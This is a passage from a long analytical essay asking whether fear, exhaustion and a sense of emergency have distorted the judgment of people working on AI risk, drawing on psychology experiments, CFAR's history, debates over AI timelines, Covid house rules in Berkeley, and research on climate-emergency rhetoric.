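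The effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. But the debaters had held their assigned positions for only minutes and would soon be arguing for something else. Someone who has spent five years on a research program, and whose salary and friendships depend on it, has stronger motives to believe in it. This shift in belief lowers the chance of doing good only if it leads people to choose worse projects or keep bad ones going.

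### Is effort to blame?

The debaters on both sides presumably worked equally hard. They came to different conclusions because they had different cases to argue, so the experiment shows the effect of taking a side but provides little evidence about the effect of effort. A campaigner who works only ten hours a week for a pause has also taken a side. A researcher who cut their week from 70 hours to 40 would still have one, because they would keep the same employer, reputation and favorite theory.

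Extreme effort could still add to the bias. People who have given up savings or friendships for a plan have more to lose by admitting that it was a mistake. Mowshowitz raised this danger in his advice to the worried. It is a reason to be wary of sacrifices that only one plan could justify, but less clearly a reason to work shorter hours.

Michael, a commenter who found the argument obviously correct in retrospect, pointed out that examining one's own judgment is also a way of trying hard. He thought people should push less hard in a direction they have already chosen. Schmied was unhappy with the post's framing too, but replied that consciously trying to be objective may not achieve what trying less hard does. The post's speculative explanation comes from active inference, a theory of the brain in which beliefs and desires are both expectations about the world. If wanting something changes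 perception, good intentions can't fully correct for it. A reader objected that beliefs and desires are easy to tell apart, since people believe what they think is already true and want what isn't true yet.

Experiments on wishful thinking support Michael's distinction. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked people to identify patterns on a screen, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognizing the threatening patterns. In three of the experiments, paying more for correct answers did not reduce this bias, even though people took longer and said they concentrated more. In a fourth, people could use extra effort to make the evidence clearer, because they had up to 40 seconds to look at or count 100 dots and judge whether most were red or blue. Larger payments did reduce the bias in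 that experiment, among those who worked harder and became more accurate.

Someone testing whether a safety method works can often get a clearer answer by being more careful, like the people counting dots. More care usually doesn't give a clearer answer about whether the method will help humanity over the next century. Hard work may therefore improve judgment about individual tasks without improving judgment about their ultimate value.

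The other half of the third premise is that effort leaves less room for reflection. Raemon's account of slack makes this plausible, but reflection doesn't automatically correct bias. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* found that people stopped gathering evidence sooner, and needed less of it, when reaching a conclusion they wanted. They also gave favorable evidence more weight, so their bias could grow as they saw more evidence. *The effects of pre-intervention mindset induction on a brief intervention* cites earlier findings that listing pros and cons after making a decision can strengthen people's commitment to it. A researcher who takes an afternoon off to reconsider a project may come back with more reasons to continue.

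### Can biased people form a sound group?

A commenter named Toby cared much more about whether the whole group acts rationally than about whether each member does. He compared the group to a court, where the prosecution and the defense argue for conclusions assigned in advance, and the better argument is supposed to win.

The debating study gives this idea some support. At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues also asked the judges, who had no side to defend, the factual questions. The judges' answers fell, on average, between those of the two teams, and the judges correctly predicted that debaters would persuade themselves. But a court needs opposing advocates and a judge with no stake in the case. AI risk work has some opposing advocates, since researchers who overrate their own program may be quick to see the harm in someone else's campaign. However, few people have the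 job of arguing that a popular project is harmful, and the funders who come closest to being judges have their own past decisions to defend.

Schmied replied that a group with no feedback about its long-term effects has no obvious way to become better calibrated than its members. A company that misreads its customers can go bankrupt, but nothing similar forces a safety group to stop. The most influential people are probably also among those who try hardest, so deferring to them could spread the bias. Toby suggested that good arguments rise in a marketplace of ideas. Schmied agreed that this happens to some extent, but suspected that a general preference for action and power also affects which ideas do well. He also thought people rarely discuss most of the possible harms on the list.

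A group can still be more reliable than its members if they make different mistakes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all AI safety work would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would probably be better than that, because individual errors would partly cancel out. If each person independently has a 51% chance of doing good, and all contributions are equally large, the chance that more people do good than harm is about 74% in a group of 1,001 and about 98% in a group of 10,001. But adding people doesn't help if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Shared urgency could make such shared mistakes more likely by pushing people toward the same few plans.

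Schmied also imagined a division of labor. People who work extremely hard would openly warn others that they can't think clearly about whether the work is good, and their colleagues would respect them more for it. The hard workers could then carry out a plan while someone less invested judged it. Schmied called this a fantasy and had never seen anyone give such a warning.

### Doing less has effects too

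Toby's other objection was that no option is neutral. If people are as responsible for the harm they fail to prevent as for the harm they cause, they can't escape responsibility by working less. Karnofsky makes a related point about policy. Giving a government the power to choose later isn't necessarily cautious, because nobody knows who will hold that power or how they will use it.

Schmied agreed that people shouldn't do nothing, and described the distortion as one consideration in favor of doing less. Toby thought his objection also applied to trying less hard, but didn't answer when Schmied asked him to explain.

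The formula clarifies part of the disagreement. If p is above 0.50, cutting output without improving judgment loses value. Someone with a 60% chance of doing good who cuts their output by a quarter needs that chance to rise to about 63% to break even. A person who uses the free time to talk to critics might well achieve this small improvement, but someone who spends it worrying about the same plan probably won't. People whose p is below 0.50 rarely know it, but working less would reduce the harm they do even if their judgment didn't improve.

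### Alarm in the body

Fear might distort judgment even in people who work moderate hours. Valentine made a strong version of this claim on LessWrong in 2022, arguing that many people there were using the body's fight-or-flight response to power an absorbing game about the end of the world. In this account, they had an inner pain they could not bear to feel, blamed it on AI, and distracted themselves from it by thinking intensely about AI strategy. Valentine had lived this way in 2015 and 2016 and came close to suicide.

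In the post, Valentine allows that the arguments for AI being dangerous may be perfectly correct. The main test is whether the body's alarm matches the situation. Valentine says that someone whose heart races over a problem they can't affect in the next few minutes is not perceiving reality accurately. Valentine suggests noticing the fear as a physical sensation, gently and repeatedly, and no longer trying to relieve it by solving AI. Valentine believed that people who acted before doing this would make the problem worse.

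Several readers recognized themselves in the description. One had used rumination about AI strategy as an escape, and found that stopping was an important step toward progress on the problem. Others were just as convinced that AI would probably kill everyone but did not feel this way. The post also dismisses the wish for an answer about the real danger as part of the addiction, which makes the theory hard to refute. A critic complained that the same reasoning could discredit concern about anything.

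Fear can also be a fitting response to a real danger. A commenter imagined someone locked in a room without water, with a five-digit combination lock on the door. Trying every combination at one per second would take about 28 hours, so the prisoner has good reason to start at once and keep going, although no single minute decides whether they live. Another reader replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help them turn the dials. Both can be right, because it makes sense to fear something that may kill you, even though the fear may be a poor guide to what to do about it. Like the house fire, the locked room has a known remedy, which AI risk lacks.

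Another objection was that people can do valuable work while still learning to manage their fear, as most people who did important work in the past probably had to. Valentine replied that nobody needs to heal completely first, but that people caught in this pattern do need to see through it before they can help. The post supports that requirement only with personal experience.

Experiments on anxiety give conflicting results about which way fear pushes people's beliefs. In the first four experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, 1,114 participants correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns but only 69.8% of those that might bring a shock or a loss. Their answers could not prevent the shock or loss, so a false belief brought them only a few seconds of comfort. This bias toward the comforting answer was stronger when the patterns were harder to read and among people who reported more anxiety.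 In a fifth experiment, it disappeared when people stood to gain money instead of losing it.

*Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, by contrast, found that making people feel threatened led them to take in more bad news. In calm conditions they took in good news more readily than bad, but under threat this imbalance disappeared. Firefighters on duty who reported more anxiety also responded more to bad news, though that result is only a correlation. Engelmann and colleagues note that critics doubt whether people favor good news in the first place.

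The results may differ because the tasks did. One set of experiments involved interpreting an ambiguous picture, and the other involved revising a belief after receiving new information. If so, frightened people in AI risk work may read too much hope into unclear signs that their project is helping, but respond well to clear evidence that it isn't. Neither study tested anyone's choice of strategy. A commenter on Valentine's post suggested testing this more directly by giving the same research problem to a group in "doom mode" and a group in "sober mode" and seeing which made more progress.

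## Have AI safety efforts gone wrong because people felt rushed?

Experiments can show that fear and hurry sometimes distort judgment, but only the history of AI risk work can show whether they have harmed the field's plans. That history is easy to misread because many people in the field have felt a sense of emergency for years. People who felt rushed will therefore have made many of the field's good decisions as well as many of its mistakes, even if feeling rushed caused none of the mistakes.

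A critic can blame urgency for a particular mistake only if the people involved felt at the time that the matter was urgent, they dropped an option or a check because of it, and a calmer group with the same aims and information would have chosen differently. Suppose a policy group publishes a report with a serious error. Urgency is to blame if the group skipped outside review to publish before a vote and a reviewer would probably have caught the error. But a group that never sends its reports to reviewers would have made the same mistake even with no vote coming up.

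Two cases come close to passing this test. One comes from the history of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills and recruited people for AI safety work. The other concerns pandemic rules in rationalists' shared houses and doesn't involve AI.

### Workshops in an emergency

CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020 and played a significant role in forming the rationality and AI safety communities. It mainly ran residential workshops lasting at least four and a half days, with about 1,900 attendances in total. Some guests later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group that Yudkowsky cofounded, or helped start the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

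Salamon, who was often in charge, looked back on those years in December 2025 in *What's going on at CFAR?*, CFAR's appeal for donations. "I was in an emergency," she wrote, and said AI had scared her all the time. At workshops she tried to put this aside and take an interest in the guests, but she was also there to make progress on AI risk. The guests she valued most were good at mathematics or programming and thought somewhat like MIRI, or seemed likely to donate, organize other alumni or spread the community's ideas. She was too tired to care much about people whose practical skills or ways of doing research were new to CFAR. Other leaders judged people similarly, and she thinks this made the alumni community narrower.

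Many staff worked at least 60 hours a week. They often traveled to run intense, personal events while exhausted, and Salamon compares the lasting strain on them and their working relationships to what happens to touring bands. Some also used CFAR's psychological techniques to help colleagues push themselves harder, a practice she now considers dubious at best.

Salamon fears that working this way again would put a lot of effort and resources into work that turned out harmful on average, counting what people could have done instead. She also fears they would learn little from it, because nobody would have personally judged most of it to be a good idea. Her worry comes from eight years in one organization. Schmied reached a similar one by argument.

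### Where urgency mattered at CFAR

The answer to the first question is clearly yes. On the second, Salamon says she gave up chances to learn from guests who might have broadened her views, and she gives tiredness as a reason.

The third question is harder, because even a calm recruiter for MIRI would have looked for mathematicians. Salamon estimates that when she joined the field in 2008, work on AI risk worldwide amounted to perhaps five full-time jobs, so it made sense to look for more people. But a calmer recruiter could have done that and still taken an interest in the other dinner guests. A former instructor named Leah, who joined CFAR for reasons other than AI risk, recalls that AI therefore had much less influence on her ideas about whom to recruit and what to teach. Her account suggests that the narrowness wasn't inevitable, although she may have differed from Salamon in how much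 AI mattered to her as well as in how rushed she felt.

The case supports the limited claim that fear and exhaustion led Salamon to overlook people she could have learned from. It is much weaker support for the claim that urgency explains CFAR's larger disappointments, because Salamon had earlier explained those differently.

In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon asked why CFAR had not made more progress on methods that help people with hard problems such as AI risk. She mostly blamed poor feedback and the desire for influence. It would take years to learn whether a technique helped with AI safety, but instructors could see at once whether guests enjoyed it, admired the staff or became more interested in AI safety careers. Testing techniques on outside problems was slow and impressed nobody, so people who skipped it tended to get more attention.

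One of these techniques was "internal double crux", in which people hold a conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they actually expect to happen. CFAR put many people through a 90-minute version about AI risk, and featured it prominently partly because it often persuaded them to take the risk seriously. Salamon once used the technique with "Bob", who had burned out badly on AI safety work. Afterward Bob was no longer very worried about burning out again, so he returned to the work, and about a year later he burned out badly again. The exercise had helped him argue himself out of a reluctance that was a useful warning. Still, a recruiter with no deadline could have made the same mistake simply from wanting more recruits.

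Concerns about status and money added to the pressure. At workshops for computer scientists between 2018 and 2020, Salamon wanted to impress the guests, so she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks and often kept quiet about opinions that might look foolish or contradict MIRI's. Most of CFAR's donations came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave largely because CFAR recruited for MIRI. A director who felt no urgency but had the same donors would have had the same reason to impress recruits.

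CFAR also deliberated at length. Someone who worked there from 2017 to 2021 recalls that the staff tried many times to agree on the organization's purpose, and failed. Its AI programs encouraged people to attend several workshops months apart, so that they had time to digest the subject. This was partly to keep the enormous stakes from overwhelming participants' basic good sense. So the staff knew about this danger, but some of them were still affected by it.

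In CFAR's September 2025 announcement of new workshops, Salamon writes that her main worry in 2020 was that she was using useless methods to get many people to think alike. She adds in a footnote that fear and urgency "helped create tricky dynamics". Treating urgency as one of several causes, as she does, fits the evidence better than treating it as the root cause.

### Reforms and a dissent

CFAR now employs all its instructors part-time and pays them by the hour, which Salamon thinks is healthier for them. This also makes it easier to ask whether CFAR should change course or shut down, because few of the staff depend on it for their income or sense of purpose. Salamon plans to review CFAR's principles every three months and announce any changes publicly. She wants to be able to close within a few months without leaving anyone stranded, and says she would rather close than go back to the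 old way of raising money. CFAR could face that choice, since in December 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months, and its November workshop had lost about $28,400.

Salamon also lists no longer being in "emergency mode" about AI among the ways she hopes to do less harm, and she expects this to help her keep her peripheral vision. In its description of a small trial workshop in 2025, CFAR similarly promised habits that would leave people perceptive and far-sighted instead of "hunkered-down, exhausted".

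Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who left in 2019, advised people not to attend. In reply to the September announcement, he wrote that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without saying so, and that these agendas were not only about AI. He thought more than 95% of participants had no such problem, and he felt unable to give details. Salamon denied that CFAR had failed in its basic duties to participants, and said that when she was recruiting someone for AI safety she generally told them. A colleague who had worked on the recruiting workshops knew of nobody the staff had exploited or treated badly, but remembered that it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then quickly decide in a staff meeting to reject them.

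Without details, outsiders can't judge who is right. But if Sabien is right that certain people lacked care or competence, a slower pace and shorter hours won't fix the problem. Sabien also warned that some people correct each mistake but keep finding new ways to fail at the same thing.

The early results are encouraging but hard to interpret. According to CFAR's *November 2025 workshop pilot program*, the first of the new workshops went quite well, and Salamon felt relaxed around the guests. Participants spent three and a half hours alternating between working on their own problems and helping each other, in blocks of about ten minutes. Similar exercises had once left many people feeling hurried or attacked, but this one felt spacious even with a full timetable. Jack Carroll, an instructor, told Salamon about liking the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them.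 Carroll later called "at war" an exaggeration. The relief came from no longer having to represent CFAR or sell anything, and partly from becoming less socially anxious.

Carroll's explanation is more about the pressure to recruit and impress than about a shortage of time. CFAR changed its hours, aims and funding sources together, so we can't tell from a successful workshop which change mattered. It also stopped trying to reduce AI risk through its workshops, a change that an AI safety group could hardly copy. The new workshops have at least continued. In June 2026, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene's *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* announced another for the autumn.

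### Was the urgency itself a mistake?

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that people were being duped into believing AGI was near, and called this "the AI timelines scam". Taylor thought that incentives to name early dates distort forecasters' beliefs, mostly without their noticing, and did not accuse most of them of lying.

Money was the main incentive. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Fear of rivals could also be an incentive. In 1982 Japan began a program to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the Defense Department started its own program. The Japanese project fell far short of its goals, and some American computer scientists later said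 privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government funding.

Critics replied that a similar essay could "prove" bias in almost any direction. AI professors, for example, had reasons to name late dates, since they wanted to look sober and remembered earlier booms that had ended in lost funding. Others objected to the word "scam" because the reasoning might be biased but honest. One commenter noted that people who sensibly give early dates extra weight in their plans may look more alarmed than their forecasts would suggest.

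Taylor's best evidence of a dropped check on forecasts is that a well-regarded person in AI risk discouraged Taylor from writing publicly about the technical arguments on timelines, because getting people to think them through might speed AI up. If such advice was common, outsiders lost a chance to correct the forecasts. But the stated concern was that the information was dangerous, and someone who felt no rush might keep dangerous information private even if AI were fifty years away. Commenters compared this secrecy to scientists keeping quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible. One proposed that forecasters publish their probabilities and say how much of their confidence rests on reasons they won't share.

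Later events have supported the people Taylor criticized. Six years afterwards, a commenter on the essay admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and wrote that the enthusiasts, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 to think people underrated AI. Patient forecasting also appears to have underestimated AI progress. Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" model estimated when AGI would arrive partly by comparing the computing power of AI systems with that of brains. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision moved the median estimate from 2053 to 2043, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that even 2043 now seems rather late.

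This doesn't refute everything Taylor said, because biased people can be right by luck, and suppressing debate is a loss even if the forecast turns out well. But the case fails as an example of urgency leading people into error, because the belief looks less mistaken now than it did in 2019, and Taylor doesn't identify a decision that open debate would have improved.

### Founding AI companies

Taylor had also heard the argument that DeepMind, China or somebody else would develop AGI soon and carelessly, so people who cared about safety had to build it first and plan their strategy in private. If this argument led safety-minded people to found or support AI companies, and it was wrong, it would be by far the most serious case.

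The argument depends on time being short. If AGI were decades away, the argument's supporters could try to persuade the other developers or get governments to regulate them. The argument also sets aside an option (staying out of the race) and a check (public discussion). So it has the right form to pass the first two questions.

But Taylor reported conversations, which don't show how any particular founder or donor decided. Founding an AI company can also bring wealth, fame and interesting technical work, and people who want those things may find an argument about rivals unusually convincing. A calm group might have made the same choice if it thought someone reckless would build AGI anyway, whether in five years or in thirty.

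Salamon suggests another cause. She hopes that teaching people to check whether their work has results they feel good about will weaken what she calls the rationalist community's tendency to enable AI companies. On that view, people go wrong by deferring to others' claims about distant benefits, which they could do without feeling rushed. The claim that rushing was to blame is important enough to take seriously, but it is too poorly documented to accept. Letters or minutes would help settle it if they showed founders or donors rejecting a specific alternative because they thought there was no time.

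### A letter and a title

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on shared safety measures. No industry-wide pause followed.

The signatories clearly thought the matter was urgent, but they were asking for more time to deliberate. The letter didn't bring about a pause, but that doesn't show that they had rushed. An ambitious request can be worth making even if it will probably fail, and a campaign with another year of preparation might also have failed. To pass the test, a critic would have to show that the organizers, in their haste, skipped something that would have worked better, such as private talks with governments.

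*AI 2027* is a smaller case with better evidence. A reader later asked whether its authors had really expected AGI so soon or had wanted to frighten people, and worried that they were exhausting their audience and crying wolf. One author answered that the forecast was sincere, although their own estimate had since shifted later by about a year. In hindsight, this author would have preferred the title *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which doesn't include a year.

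This example fails on the second question. The team discussed the title at length and then ran a survey to choose it, in which this author's second choice was *Crunchtime 2027*. They felt urgency and regretted the result, but they hadn't skipped the check. The title may not have been much of a mistake anyway, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters again expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

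### House rules that nobody could change

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several rationalist group houses in Berkeley adopted strict rules to prevent infection. One LessWrong writer thought the rules were obviously too cautious, yet the houses kept them for most of a year. Raemon's explanation was that by the time it made sense to reassess the rules, change depended on whether people had the spare energy and emotional skill to shift their attitudes during the crisis, and no longer on whether the caution was justified.

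Housemates have to agree on such rules, so one person who is too worn out to reopen the question can keep the rules in place for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each housemate independently has an 85% chance of being able to face the discussion. The chance that everyone can face it is about 72% in a house of two (0.85²) but only about 27% in a house of eight (0.85⁸).

The case fits the pattern on all three questions. The danger felt urgent, residents failed to review the rules, and people with more energy would probably have relaxed them sooner. But calm people can also get stuck with strict rules if any resident can veto a change, because the most cautious one then sets the rules. That person may have had a good medical reason. Many people were also waiting for a vaccine, so rules that look excessive afterwards may have been sensible precautions at the time.

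Adopting strict rules quickly was probably right, since infections were spreading and nobody knew much. The mistake came later, when people were too tired to revise the rules. Something similar could happen to an AI safety coalition that agreed on a strategy during an alarming month. If every member had to consent to a review, the most exhausted one could keep an outdated plan in place.

### Mistakes of moving too slowly

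A fair search for mistakes also has to include people who waited too long. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (April 2025) that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and should have been working on solutions. Elmore thinks people keep debating timelines because it feels like a game with a right answer, even though most updates to their timelines shouldn't change what they do.

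The same test applies to the opposite claim, that people weren't alarmed enough. Did people feel that they had time, did they put off a useful action because of it, and would a more alarmed group have acted sooner and done better? Elmore's complaint addresses only the first two questions. Many people did spend time on forecasts. But critics on both sides tend to assume that the alternative would have worked, and it isn't clear that an earlier campaign would have won a pause or that a calmer CFAR would have developed better techniques.

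Whether a decision seems rushed can also depend on when someone judges it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how belief in short timelines spread in late 2024 and early 2025, met skepticism later in 2025, and returned in early 2026, when many experts suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion. As with Jurkovic's shifting forecasts, a decision could look hasty and then prescient within months. A fair judgment depends on what people could have known when they decided, and on whether they skipped anything that would have told them more.

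Personal retrospectives can't fully solve this problem. Salamon wrote both of her accounts after changing her mind about CFAR. The 2022 account stresses influence and weak feedback, while the 2025 account gives fear much more space. Both may be accurate, but later beliefs partly shape how people remember the past. A note from 2015 recording whom CFAR chose not to invite back, and why, would be better evidence than either account.

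## What can AI risk advocates learn from climate emergency rhetoric?

Few AI risk campaigns are old enough to judge by their results, but advocates can compare their work with climate campaigns. For ten years, climate campaigners have been asking governments to declare an emergency, and activists have been naming dates for catastrophe for much longer.

### From one city to 40 countries

In May 2016 Australian campaigners launched a petition asking parliaments and councils to declare a climate emergency and mobilize as countries do in wartime. The Australian city of Darebin made the first declaration that year, according to Quartz.

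The idea spread quickly after October 2018, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report on 1.5°C of global warming. The Scottish and Welsh governments declared emergencies on consecutive days in April 2019. The British House of Commons passed a non-binding motion on May 1, and the European Parliament followed in November. *Risk? Crisis? Emergency?* (McHugh, Lemos and Morrison, 2021) reports that 1,488 jurisdictions in 30 countries had made declarations by May 2020. The latest count from the campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration is 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries, home to more than a billion people.

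Most councils that declare a climate emergency ask for less than the word "emergency" suggests. A typical council sets up a process to write an action plan, asks for a report within three to six months, and leaves its normal rules in place.

### What the critics fear

In *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019), the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme argues that an emergency can reduce policy to a single number. He objects to judging governments mainly by when they reach net-zero carbon emissions. Emissions stand in for global temperature, which stands in for regional weather, which is only one of many things that affect people's well-being. A government could therefore meet its carbon target and leave people worse off. Dangers that nobody has declared an emergency, such as drug-resistant infections, also get less attention. Hulme includes AI among the changes that a narrow focus on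 carbon could lead people to overlook.

He would rather governments pursued the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals together. But those goals have 169 targets, and a government balancing so many can justify almost any choice. His criticism is more convincing than his remedy, and it could also apply to a pause in AI development. A pause gives people more time, which reduces the danger only if they use it well. Campaigners who care only about whether governments adopt a pause might accept one that achieves very little.

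Fixed deadlines cause different problems. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, including Hulme, 2019) traces the origin of the claim that the world had 12 years left. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Policymakers later expressed this as a temperature limit, first 2°C above pre-industrial levels and then 1.5°C. Scientists converted the limit into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit before crossing it, and then into the time left. The IPCC's 2018 report estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headlines presented the early end of that range as the last chance to avoid catastrophe.

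Most climate harm is likely to be gradual or intermittent, so Asayama and colleagues fear that people will accuse scientists of crying wolf if the deadline passes without the predicted disaster. They also expect governments to extend the deadline instead of meeting it. For example, a government could allow temperatures to overshoot 1.5°C temporarily, or support solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet without reducing emissions.

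They base this second prediction partly on the 2012 scarcity games, in which players who were short of time borrowed more of it. That is weaker support than it seemed in 2019, since those players may have borrowed more simply because they ran out more often. But governments have a more obvious reason to move a deadline, which is to avoid appearing to have failed.

Hulme also fears that governments will suspend rights and normal politics, as they do in wars. Hodder and Martin (2009), in *Climate crisis?*, are more concerned about movements themselves. Campaigners who believe that only governments can act fast enough may neglect public support, and a later government can then reverse what they achieved. Activists who want the most ambitious targets can also present them as humanity's only option and accuse everyone else of selling out. AI risk advocates could easily divide in this way, between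 people who campaign for a pause and people who do safety work inside AI companies.

### Why others defend the word

Many people defend the word "emergency" because they think it is accurate. McHugh and colleagues quote scientists who say they have a moral duty to warn humanity of catastrophic threats and "tell it like it is". On this view, scientists who believe the danger is urgent would mislead people by choosing milder words because they are more popular.

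The emergency frame may also help campaigners influence institutions. Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* summarizes a 2021 review by James Patterson and colleagues, who think the frame can give new groups a platform in political debates. For example, the worldwide school strikes drew attention to climate change in new ways. Even Asayama and colleagues accept that deadlines may have helped the youth movement grow.

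Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Emergency Hazard*, a reply to Hulme, accepts that an emergency could crowd out other concerns but considers the risk worth taking. It also doubts that the world could focus only on emissions for long, because climate change involves millions of separate decisions. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025), written during the Los Angeles wildfires, argues that urgent wording matters even if it doesn't inspire anyone to act.

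### What followed the declarations

Patterson's team and McHugh and colleagues based their reviews on earlier research about crises and did not measure what governments did after declaring a climate emergency. Both teams expected the results to vary. Patterson's team thought faster decisions might curtail people's rights or treat only the symptoms of a problem, especially in highly polarized or authoritarian countries.

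McHugh and colleagues distinguish "treatment policy", which addresses the cause of a problem, from "placebo policy", which shows that a government is doing something. They expect leaders to choose treatment when they see an emergency as a political opportunity and a placebo when they see it as a threat. Australia's response to coral bleaching resembles a placebo, because the government concentrated on restoring reefs and helping them adapt but made little effort to cut emissions.

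Other emergencies have clearly shifted power. In the United States, the executive gained power relative to Congress after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again during the global financial crisis. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government bought health equipment without the usual open bidding and parliamentary scrutiny.

Local climate declarations seem to have been much milder. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* describes a study of 300 of them, which found that none had suspended normal politics. Councils used their declarations to signal that they would take climate change into account in planning and other policies, and to start discussions with social movements and businesses. This is good evidence against the fear that declarations lead to authoritarian government, but weaker evidence against the fear of placebo policy, because a council can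 signal a change without reducing emissions.

Climate Emergency Declaration gives an estimate that the British declarations and the resulting plans will prevent about 2.5 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, but it doesn't say who made the estimate or how. Councils that declare an emergency probably already cared more about the climate, so a fair evaluation would have to account for what they would have done anyway.

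Climate Emergency Declaration reports that some emergency declarations faced a backlash in 2025, as right-wing populist parties gained influence in European and Australian councils. Hodder and Martin had warned about reversals like this, but these parties might have opposed the same policies whatever they were called.

### Does the wording change minds?

Experiments provide better evidence about wording, but they measure only its immediate effects. In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) showed people Twitter news posts using the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". More than 2,300 people took part, according to Grist. The wording made no difference to participants' fear, hope, support for climate policies or intention to take political action. "Climate emergency" did make the news seem less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change", but Axios' *What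 moves the climate communications needle* (2021) describes this effect as small. The subject of a story mattered more than the term. Feldman told Grist that stories about people taking action tend to make readers hopeful.

Larger experiments also found little benefit from stronger terms. The Conversation's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024) describes one with a nationally representative sample of 5,137 Americans. About 70% said they were concerned when the question used "climate change" or "global warming", compared with 65% when it used "crisis" or "emergency", according to Canada's National Observer (2024). The stronger terms did not make people feel more urgency or make them more willing to act. They were also less familiar, which may explain some of the gap.

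In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested ten terms on a total of 6,132 people in two experiments. The choice of term did not affect people's willingness to act in either experiment. In the first, which covered 63 countries, 74% were willing to act, and in the second, in the United States, 57% were.

A word can excite people without persuading them. *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?* (Wilson and Orlove, 2019) cites laboratory measurements in which "climate crisis" produced more than three times the bodily response that "climate change" did among Republicans. But Feldman and Hart's participants did not change their views. On this evidence, the word "emergency" helps campaigners less than they think and puts people off less than critics think.

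These results may not carry over fully to AI. People have heard about climate change for decades, and many have settled opinions about it. Opinions about AI risk are newer, so wording might affect them more.

Deadlines seem to have more effect than labels. Patrice Kohl and colleagues tested a news article with the 12-year message in an experiment with more than 1,000 people, described in the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. The article's readers saw climate change as a greater threat than a control group did, and were more supportive of making it a government priority. They were also more confident that people could do something about it, whereas critics had predicted despair.

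How a writer expresses a deadline also matters. Ozlem Tetik and David Faro compared fixed dates, such as "by 2030", with the time left, such as "within 7 years". Articles that gave the time left had a 25% higher engagement rate, according to London Business School. If 40 out of 1,000 readers would click on an article with a date, about 50 would click on one with a countdown. Clicking on an article is very different from giving political support, but a related study found that countdowns also increased donations to protect an endangered species.

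Advocates can get attention by emphasizing opportunity as well as danger. Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (2026) summarizes an experiment with real climate headlines and opening sentences, rewritten to stress either crisis or opportunity. The opportunity versions made people more willing to read and share the articles, and people remembered them more accurately.

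### When the date passes

None of these experiments tested whether deadlines damage credibility in the long run, because participants gave their answers before the deadline arrived. The evidence about missed deadlines comes from history.

In mid-1980 Helen Caldicott, a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons, told audiences, "We have six months to save the world." She thought nuclear war would be a real possibility if Ronald Reagan won that November's presidential election. Reagan won, but no nuclear war followed. Hodder and Martin write that Caldicott's exaggerations alienated some people but her scare tactics attracted many others over the years. The antinuclear movement was still strong in 1982, when millions marched. It faded almost completely after the Cold War ended in 1989, although both sides still had enough weapons to kill tens of millions of people.

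Climate campaigners have also given dates that proved wrong. In 2007 some Arctic specialists predicted that the summer sea ice would disappear before 2013. The ice was still there in 2013, but most declarations of a climate emergency came several years later. Hulme (2018), in *Against climate emergency*, complained that the world had seen such deadlines many times before. If so, new deadlines attracted followers even after earlier ones had failed.

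These cases show that a movement can survive a missed deadline, but not that missing one is harmless, since both movements might have grown larger without the failed predictions. Caldicott's movement seems to have suffered more when the public stopped feeling threatened than when her deadline passed.

### What the language does to campaigners

There is much less evidence about how emergency language affects the people who use it. A member of the public may read one alarming article and forget it, while campaign staff may repeat the same message every day for years.

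Wilson and Orlove reviewed research on emotion and time pressure to assess how urgent language might affect climate decisions. They think urgent language changes how much information people gather and which options they consider, but that the size and direction of the effect vary between people and organizations. Urgent messages may most affect people who are already alarmed, and may raise their stress enough to harm their decisions. Wilson and Orlove also describe people who perform well under time pressure but rely too much on strategies that worked before, even in new situations. Such a person might run a familiar campaign very well but be slow to notice that AI risk requires a different one.

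These are predictions, mostly from studies unrelated to climate change. Wilson and Orlove say it is unclear whether the effects of time pressure on thinking persist in climate decisions, which involve long delays, great uncertainty and many people who have to cooperate.

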